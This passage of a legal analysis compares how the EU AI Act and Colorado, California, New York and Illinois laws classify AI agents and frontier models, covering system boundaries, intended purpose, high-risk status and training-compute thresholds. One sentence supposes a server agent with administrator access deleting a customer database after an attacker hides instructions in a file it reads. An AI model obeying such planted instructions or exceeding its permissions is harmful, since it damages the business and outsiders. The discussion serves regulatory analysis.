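In answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Commission's AI Act Service Desk says that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. It will also be an AI system, because it will usually have some form of interface, which recital 97 treats as a system component.

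The Service Desk explains the word "typically" by noting that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use it for different things. The hedge is fair because some companies may use the term for a bare model, and others for a scripted bot that would fail the inference test.

The Service Desk's reliance on the interface is less convincing. An agent that checks a company's invoices every night may have no chat window or screen, but it still has a scaffold, a memory and access to a bank account, which do far more than an interface to turn a model into a working system. Recital 97 gives the interface only as an example, so the Service Desk could have reached its conclusion without relying on the interface.

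In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions, according to *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The worry seems overstated, since a tool call counts as a decision under the EU definition, as it does under the OECD's. Nannini and colleagues say without qualification that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1), while Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents do. The Service Desk describes the Commission's regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

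### Which tools belong to the system

It is much harder to say where an agent ends. Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, which makes the agent high-risk. While assessing one applicant, the agent looks her up with a search engine, uses a payment service to buy a copy of her degree certificate, and asks another company's agent to confirm that the certificate is genuine. The search turns up a disciplinary case about someone else with the same name, and the agent moves the applicant down the list.

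The model and the scaffold are clearly part of the system. The search engine, the payment service and the other company's agent could also be parts of it, or they could belong to its environment. The definition guidelines support either view. The Commission says that a system's "machine" includes the software components that enable it to function, and a search engine is arguably such a component for this agent. But the Commission also says that a system's environment includes digital spaces and software ecosystems, which describes a search engine equally well.

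Article 15(4), which Gardhouse and colleagues reprint, comes closest to addressing where a system ends. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", particularly errors that result from interaction with people or "other systems". The legislators evidently assumed that a system has a boundary and that some other systems are outside it, but they didn't say how to find that boundary.

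On the widest reading, the system includes everything the agent calls during a task. This makes some sense, because the applicant's ranking came from the model and the search result together, and a regulator who examined only the model and the scaffold would miss part of the explanation. But it would be demanding for the provider, who would have to document the search engine, include it in the accuracy figures that Article 15 requires, and keep the combination performing consistently while the search company changed its rankings at will. If the agent could choose its own tools, the system would have different parts from one applicant to the next. Realistically, the provider would have to either fix a short list of tools or get cooperation from their suppliers. Article 25(4), which Nannini and colleagues mention, requires suppliers to give some assistance, but a small company is unlikely to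 get much technical access from a large search company.

On a narrower reading, the agent ends at the connector, the code that sends a query or a payment instruction and receives the reply. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) suggests this reading when it describes agents as compound software systems that act within an environment, and tools as the software through which they act. Nannini and colleagues also list payment gateways, email and calendars as "external systems" in their survey of nine kinds of agent.

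The provider would then be responsible for how the agent uses a service, but not for how the service works. It would have to make the agent check that a search result concerns the right person and handle a payment that goes through twice. It would also be responsible for the permissions it gives the agent. Nannini and colleagues mention an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. On this reading, that limit is a feature of the system.

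The weakness is that a provider could move the ranking of applicants into an outside service and claim that its own agent only fetches a number. The Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems would block at least some of these attempts. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft requires several AI systems to be assessed as a whole, including where agents are involved, if they have a combined purpose or their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons sees this as closing off "artificial segmentation". A regulator might therefore consider the degree-checking agent and the hiring agent together when deciding whether the arrangement is high-risk. But the rule concerns combinations of AI systems, so it wouldn't obviously cover an ordinary payment service. It also determines only the risk category, not who has to fix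 the other company's agent.

Bristows suggests that a main agent and the sub-agents it delegates to may be one system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents are sold independently or work only as internal components. By this test, the degree-checking agent is a separate AI system with its own provider, while a sub-agent that the hiring company wrote for its own product is part of that product. The provider would first have to count its systems to know how many conformity assessments it needs, which are the checks a high-risk system must go through before sale. If the same test applied to ordinary tools, a search engine could be part of a product that bundles it but not part of one that calls it under a separate contract.

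The connector reading fits Article 15(4) best. If everything an agent interacted with became part of it, the article's reference to "other systems" would cover little. The choice of reading wouldn't excuse the mistake about the applicant, because the provider has to guard against errors both inside and outside the agent. But it would affect how much the provider must prove about the search engine, and whether a change to the search engine counts as a change to the agent.

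Nannini and colleagues, like Bristows, advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to, the data it handles and the people it affects. This is good advice on any of these readings, but an inventory doesn't determine who is responsible for each item. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's tacit assumption that people can draw a meaningful boundary around a system when it is deployed, which is harder to maintain for agents. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines that may help clarify how Article 25 divides responsibilities among the companies involved. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses, including hiring, to December 2, 2027.

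The answer matters much less for an agent that only tidies documentation. According to the Service Desk, the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, which is probably most agents. The heavier duties apply to far fewer systems. The Commission says in the closing remarks of its guidelines on the definition that the "vast majority" of AI systems "will not be subject to any regulatory requirements under the AI Act".

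## Laws that apply according to what a system is used for

Most of the AI Act's heavy obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and a system is usually classed as high-risk because of the use its provider intends. Colorado and California also regulate automated decisions by use. The laws differ on whose description of the use counts, and on how much a human can contribute to a decision before the software is no longer covered.

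### The EU's high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act in two ways. The first concerns regulated products, such as radio equipment and cableways. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second, which matters more for most agents, covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The listed uses are in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

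An agent can work in one of these areas without being high-risk, because Annex III lists particular uses within each area and the list is exhaustive. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf rather than for the police, so the law-enforcement entries don't cover its system.

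Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is what the provider says in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Providers therefore have to classify their own products before anyone has used them. National regulators can check the classification and penalize a provider who misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

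Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list. An agent that only suggests a ranking of job applicants is as much a high-risk system as one that also sends the rejection letters, so the four levels of autonomy in the OECD's 2026 paper don't affect the classification. The Commission treats human oversight as something the provider of a high-risk system must arrange, and doesn't accept oversight alone as a reason to exempt a system from the high-risk class.

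Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has finished, looks for patterns in past human decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. The Commission gives the example of a system that writes job descriptions. The system is exempt if a recruiter has already set the tasks and required skills, but it is high-risk if it decides which skills the job needs, because that choice affects who can get the job.

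A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's reliability or performance at work. A minor component of an agentic system also cannot use the exemption if the combined system is high-risk under the draft's rule that connected AI systems are assessed as a whole.

### An agent sold for any task

Intended purpose is easy to establish for a product called something like "applicant ranker", but much harder for an agent whose seller invites customers to give it any office task. The seller could argue that hiring isn't part of the intended purpose because it never specified that use.

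The Commission rejects that argument in its draft. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A capable general-purpose agent can rank résumés, so on this reading it is high-risk unless its provider consistently limits it or excludes high-risk uses.

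A provider that wants to exclude high-risk uses has to set limits that are clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials, not only in its terms of service. If the terms prohibit using the system for hiring but the product page gives résumé screening as an example, the provider is still selling a high-risk system.

It makes sense to stop companies from avoiding the rules by keeping their product descriptions vague. But the reading fits the definition poorly, because the definition refers to the use the provider specified, and a provider could ask the courts to reject it. The rule also seems fairly easy to satisfy. The passage requires consistent wording and doesn't mention technical blocks, so a company could presumably write careful exclusions for every Annex III use and sell exactly the same agent, though its customers might ignore the exclusions.

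The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance-software company, the consultation ran until July 23 and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. Like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they won't be binding.

### When a user becomes the provider

Suppose the seller of an office agent properly excludes hiring, and a small recruitment firm uses it to rank applicants anyway. Article 25(1) describes three ways in which somebody else can take on a provider's duties:

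- They put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- They substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk.
- They change the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these appears to fit the recruitment firm. If so, the firm would have to document the agent, test its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment, even though it only typed an instruction.

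A lawyer for the firm could reply that the firm misused the agent but didn't change its intended purpose. That purpose depends on what the provider wrote, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have a provider's duties for a system that was ranking real applicants, so a regulator would probably reject it where a firm had made the agent a regular part of its hiring. A manager who once asks an office agent which of two candidates looks better is a harder case. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines on Article 25 may settle it.

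Whether typing this instruction makes the recruitment firm a provider also depends on the seller's marketing, which the firm may never have read. If the seller had advertised the agent for any task without excluding hiring, the agent would already have been high-risk under the Commission's draft. The rule about changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that weren't already high-risk, so the firm would remain a deployer, with lighter duties than a provider.

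Under Article 25(2), an original provider normally has to cooperate with whoever takes over its role and supply the necessary information. But it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that ignores such an exclusion therefore takes on the provider's duties and may not get the documentation it needs to meet them. That may be fair to the seller, but it makes good documentation of the ranking system less likely.

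### The 2026 amendments

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them. The duties for Annex III systems now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

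Besides changing dates, the amendments add new prohibited practices and, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), "a range of scope clarifications". They appear to leave unchanged the two definitions that matter most here, "AI system" and "intended purpose". The Commission's May draft already used the new dates but still quoted both definitions in their original wording.

The Act also exempts most systems that reached the market before a cut-off date, unless their designs later change significantly. This exemption will be awkward to apply to agents. A company may replace an agent's model every few months and add tools in between, and it isn't obvious which of these changes would count as significant.

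### Transparency duties that reach agents

Under the Omnibus, most of the transparency duties in Article 50 still start on August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled, the law firm Cobalt (2026) notes. These duties don't depend on Annex III, so they apply to many agents that aren't high-risk.

Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers an agent that calls a restaurant or emails a job applicant. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must also mark the output so that software can identify it as synthetic. According to AKOS, systems already on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking rule. Deployers' main duties are to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

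These rules address deception, which is only one of the risks an agent poses. An agent that mainly calls other software may never interact directly with a person, and an engineer who installed an agent for their own use already knows that it is AI. The duty to tell people about the AI would not limit what the agent is allowed to do in either case.

### Colorado's two acts

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law in any US state, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It defined an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2023 definition. The law classed a system as "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those with significant effects on matters such as a person's job, loan or housing. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The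 law firm Proskauer (2026) lists risk-management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews among the law's "onerous requirements" for employers.

The legislature replaced this law before anyone had enforced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new one on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The main changes are these:

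| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Any technology that computes an output from personal data |
| Link to the decision | Makes it, or is a substantial factor | Materially influences it |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk programs, impact assessments | Documentation, notices, explanations, correction of data, human review |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines automated decision-making technology as "a technology that processes personal data and uses computation to generate output" that people use "to make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. The definition doesn't mention AI, inference or autonomy. The two credit scorecards that Poretschkin and Naeven built might be classified differently under the EU's inference test, but both would qualify in Colorado if a lender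 used them.

Personal data has the same meaning as in Colorado's privacy law, roughly information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. The condition excludes software that never handles this information, such as an agent that only forecasts copper prices. Many agents will meet it unintentionally, since emails, customer records and server logs contain a lot of personal data. The more important limit is that someone has to use the output for a decision about a person.

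The duties apply only if the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical uses don't count. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

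On August 11, 2026, the attorney general's office proposed rules to define "materially influence" more precisely. It asked the public which of two tests it should use, and the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) warns that the choice will determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. The comment period ran to October 26, and the statute requires rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027.

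Some exclusions cover ordinary software, such as calculators, databases, firewalls and spell-checkers. Others cover activities, including advertising, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and system reliability. A tool used solely to summarize, translate or draft material for human review of administrative processing is also excluded.

The Colorado General Assembly set no separate duties for general-purpose models and no computing threshold, but it did exclude some general chat tools. Technology that answers questions or generates content for consumers in ordinary language is outside the definition if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. The exclusion suits a chatbot better than an agent. Its listed purposes are providing information, making recommendations, answering questions and generating content, and they do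 not include rejecting an applicant in an employer's hiring software, as an agent might.

In Colorado, the recruitment firm's office agent falls under the law because the firm has configured it for hiring and uses it to rank applicants. The seller has documentation duties only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the agent for hiring decisions. The firm doesn't become a developer as long as it keeps the modified agent for internal use. It has a deployer's duties, which include telling applicants about the technology, explaining its role within 30 days of a rejection, and offering human review where commercially reasonable.

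Colorado's approach to redirected agents seems more workable than the EU's because it doesn't require a small user to take on a manufacturer's duties. The drawback is that nobody may have tested the agent for hiring. Colorado relies on rejected applicants to notice errors and complain, but they can't sue under the act because only the attorney general can enforce it.

### The challenge in court

xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 act on several constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarizes a related argument that companies would feel pressure to adjust their systems until the results matched across demographic groups.

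On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. The suspension protects companies from penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The news site HR Dive (2026) reported that xAI would seek that injunction, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

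The case was still going in October, when Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement of the new act as suspended too. That may be an overstatement, since the parties had asked the judge to suspend enforcement of the 2024 act. The new act also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the arguments above. A challenge to rules about notices and human review would need different arguments. (Federal attempts to override state AI laws are a separate threat.)

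### California's rules on automated decisions

California regulates automated decisions through its consumer privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care. These businesses must give notice before using the technology, explain its role to people who ask, and in some cases let people opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for these decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

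The definition resembles Colorado's, with personal information and computation as its main elements, but the technology must also replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Technology does this when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on each of an agent's rejections doesn't meet that standard.

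Whether California's rules cover an agent can therefore depend on how a company sets it up and trains its staff. An employer could take an agent outside the rules by having a trained recruiter review every case properly. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, which may be one of the rules' aims. To know whether the rules apply, a regulator has to find out how the recruiter reviewed the cases. A setting that requires a person's approval proves little on its own, because that person may not be paying attention.

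California's rules are also narrower because they exempt several kinds of data that Colorado's act covers, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

### Two agents under the three regimes

The first example is an agent that ranks job applicants. A company gives it 400 applications, and it returns a list of the best 20, which a recruiter uses to arrange interviews.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent sold to rank job applicants is clearly high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include ranking tools, even those whose results a recruiter can override, because the ranking is still a primary input to the decision. The exemption for minor tasks doesn't apply because the agent evaluates people using their personal data. In Colorado, the ranking very probably "materially influences" the choice of whom to interview, though this depends on the final rules. California's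 rules apply if the recruiter invites the top 20 without looking further, but not if she reads the other applications and makes her own choice.

Small changes to the facts can change which laws apply. If the company is choosing freelancers, EU and California law still cover the decision, but Colorado's act refers only to work that may create an employer-employee relationship. If the agent decides who sees a job advertisement instead of who gets an interview, it may still be high-risk under EU law, but Colorado's act excludes advertising.

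The second agent runs commands on a retailer's servers. The retailer bought it to install updates, fix faults and free up disk space, and gave it administrator access to every machine. The agent could delete the customer database, publish passwords or shut down the business for a week, either by mistake or because an attacker hid instructions in a file it reads.

The nearest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure such as cloud services and data centers. To qualify, the agent must be intended as a safety component, and in the Commission's view its user must be an organization that a member state has formally identified as critical. An ordinary retailer is not such an organization. Even a cloud company's server agent would usually not count as a safety component, because the draft limits the term to systems that help prevent physical harm to people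 or property. The draft's example for digital infrastructure is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. Deleting every customer's files causes no physical damage. The draft also excludes AI that companies use solely for cybersecurity.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, whatever its purpose. A lawyer could argue that this covers a server agent whose mistake might switch off a data center's cooling. For critical infrastructure, however, only systems that perform one of six protective functions qualify under the draft, so the argument would probably fail.

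The seller could still accidentally bring the server agent into the high-risk class by advertising it for any task without excluding hiring. That classification would not depend on the agent's access to the servers, and the seller could reverse it by editing its sales materials.

Colorado's act doesn't apply to the server agent's ordinary work. The logs it reads probably contain personal data, but nobody uses its output to decide anything about a person, and the act also excludes system reliability and cybersecurity. California's rules don't apply either. Neither would apply even if the agent worked for a benefits office and erased its records, because although thousands of people might miss a payment, the agent would have made no decision about any of them.

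| | EU | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ranks applicants | High-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice | Covered if the ranking affects the outcome | Covered unless a human is properly involved |
| Agent that runs commands on servers | Normally not high-risk | Not covered | Not covered |

### Proportion and its price

The basic argument for use-based law is that the same technology does very different jobs. The Commission defends Annex III as "targeted and proportionate" because it spares most systems from unnecessary burdens. It justifies the hiring entries on the grounds that recruitment is the main way into the labor market, employers have far more power and information than applicants, and a bad decision can harm someone's whole career. Putting the same duties on a documentation agent would cost its maker a lot without protecting anyone from discrimination.

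Use-based rules can also outlast changes in technology. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new Colorado act as shifting attention from the technology to its outcomes. A rejected applicant gets the same explanation whether the employer used an agent, a simple formula or a technology not yet invented.

These are good arguments for regulating decisions about people, but they apply less well to the server agent, whose danger comes from its permissions and not from the sector it works in. Osmond and Jego's complaint that legal definitions overlook tool permissions applies fully here. Giving the retailer's agent read-only access would remove much of the risk, and giving it the power to delete backups would add to it, but neither would change its classification in any of the three regimes.

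A defender of use-based law could argue that contracts, cybersecurity rules and ordinary liability already deal with broken servers, and that the retailer has every reason to protect its own database. This argument is reasonable when the damage stays inside the company that chose the agent, but weaker when the agent harms outsiders, who had no say in its permissions. Liability might compensate them afterwards, but none of these three regimes would have required anyone to test the agent first.

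The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses without a new act of Parliament, but under Article 7(1) a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could therefore add some server agents under critical infrastructure, but not the retailer's agent, because none of the areas covers running an ordinary company's computers.

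## Laws that apply according to how much computing trained the model

The retailer's server agent is outside all three use-based regimes, however much damage it could do. Other laws may still apply to the model inside it, because they cover models according to how much computation was used to train them, regardless of their purpose. The EU uses this measure for general-purpose models, and California, New York and Illinois use it for the very largest models. The duties normally fall on the company that trained the model. If the firm that sold the server agent only rents its model, neither that firm nor the retailer has these duties.

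### The EU's two steps

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems. The definition applies however the company releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

The definition contains no number, but the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include one. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission published the guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them on November 19 as C(2025) 7719 final.

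The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and it can misclassify models. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it produces text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it isn't a general-purpose model because it can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

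Article 51 then sets out which general-purpose models have systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

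A provider whose model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This argument should get easier as the model ages, because the legal test compares it with the best models available while the threshold stays the same.

### How to count the operations

A provider can estimate training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method uses the rule of thumb given earlier, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment. Processing the fragment takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four more.

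The European Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion fragments of training data:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Microsoft published the same two figures for Phi-3-mini, a chat model small enough to run on a phone. Its training compute works out to about three quarters of the indicative threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations. Such a model can hold a conversation, summarize documents and write simple code, so its provider would be unwise to rely on the threshold alone.

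When a model uses only some of its weights at a time, P in the formula is the number it uses for each fragment. If a model has 600 billion weights but uses 40 billion of them for each fragment, P is 40 billion, and the total is a fifteenth of what it would be if P included every weight.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak which the chips achieve on average:

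C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^23 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^25 in 29 days and 10^26 in nine and a half months.

The count is cumulative and, under Recital 111, includes computing used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's life, so reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results, adds to the total. Tests that only measure the model generally don't count, and neither does generating synthetic data that is already publicly accessible. Computing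 used when customers run the model doesn't count either. The Commission deals separately with merged weights and with outsiders who modify a model, for whom it uses a test of one third of the original compute.

The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a provider could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when it had used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

### Designation below the threshold

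A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still enter the systemic-risk class if the Commission designates it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria:

- the number of weights, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, which can include biological sequences as well as text and images
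- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's adaptability, its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to"
- the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users.

The reference to tools is surprising in a list about models, since a model has no access to tools until someone's scaffold provides them. The reference gives the Commission a reason to consider how a model performs inside typical agents as well as how it answers test questions.

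Designation probably wouldn't help with the server agent. The Commission would have to find capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which the agent's model may not have. It would also put the duties on the model's provider, who may never have heard of the retailer and can't change the agent's permissions.

As of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold. It can also amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but doesn't appear to have done so.

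### The California and New York definitions

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Its definitions build on one another, as the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, makes clear:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | An engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs |
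| Foundation model | An AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |

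California's legislature defined "artificial intelligence model" using the state's standard definition of artificial intelligence, which it adapted from the OECD's in AB 2885. A model is therefore a kind of system in California, whereas EU law doesn't treat a model alone as a system. Read literally, California's definition could cover a whole assembled agent. This would rarely change who has duties, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing to train a frontier model, and writing a scaffold isn't training.

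California counts the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to whole-number arithmetic. The EU counts only floating-point operations, but this difference matters little as long as developers train large models mainly with floating-point numbers.

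A company can become a frontier developer under California law before its model is finished, because it only has to begin training with the intention of using enough computing to pass the law's threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and include summaries of their risk assessments in their release reports. The law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so frontier developers below the revenue threshold do not face them.

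Consider a young company that has a lot of investors' money and few customers. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each chip, the nine-and-a-half-month run described above would cost about $140 million, which such a company might well be able to raise. It would then be a frontier developer with duties under SB 53, but the attorney general couldn't obtain the act's civil penalties if it ignored them. (The law's protections for whistleblowers do apply to smaller frontier developers, and employees can enforce them in court.)

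New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now has definitions nearly identical to California's. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendment aligned the law more closely with California's. The bill text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and its definition of an AI model.

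The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, but again only large frontier developers have to pay.

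Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The seller of the server agent is therefore outside the RAISE Act if it rents its model, even if that model is a frontier model.

Both legislatures clearly had agents in mind when they defined catastrophic risk. The definition includes a cyberattack that a frontier model conducts "with no meaningful human oversight", if the attack could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. But it would not cover the same attack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. In the findings at the start of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, California's legislators acknowledge that models behind the frontier "may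 pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and, by January 1, 2027, recommend whether to update "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider how early and how easily a company can tell whether it is covered, and whether others can verify this. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the computing threshold would take a new statute.

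### Illinois and the threat of federal preemption

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely mirrors the California and New York framework. It has the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027, though the transparency report and audit requirements start a year later, according to American Legal Blogger. The audits are new, and they require developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

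New Jersey may be a fourth state. A map in MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* shows it as having passed an AI safety law by May 2026, which conflicts with the lawyers' count, in which Illinois is third.

The similarity among the three laws reflects which bills were able to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A threshold of 10^26 and a high revenue line probably made these bills easier to pass, because they exempted nearly every company in the state.

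Federal law could override, or "preempt", all three. In a framework described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The framework would let states keep general laws, such as those on fraud and consumer protection.

The distinction between developing AI and using it also appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would block state laws on the development of models for three years but not laws on their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace the three frontier laws. A law like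 Colorado's, which regulates the use of AI in decisions about people rather than models of a certain size, would be more likely to survive.

The draft would have replaced state requirements for frontier models with federal ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far, but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

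Several other proposals followed:

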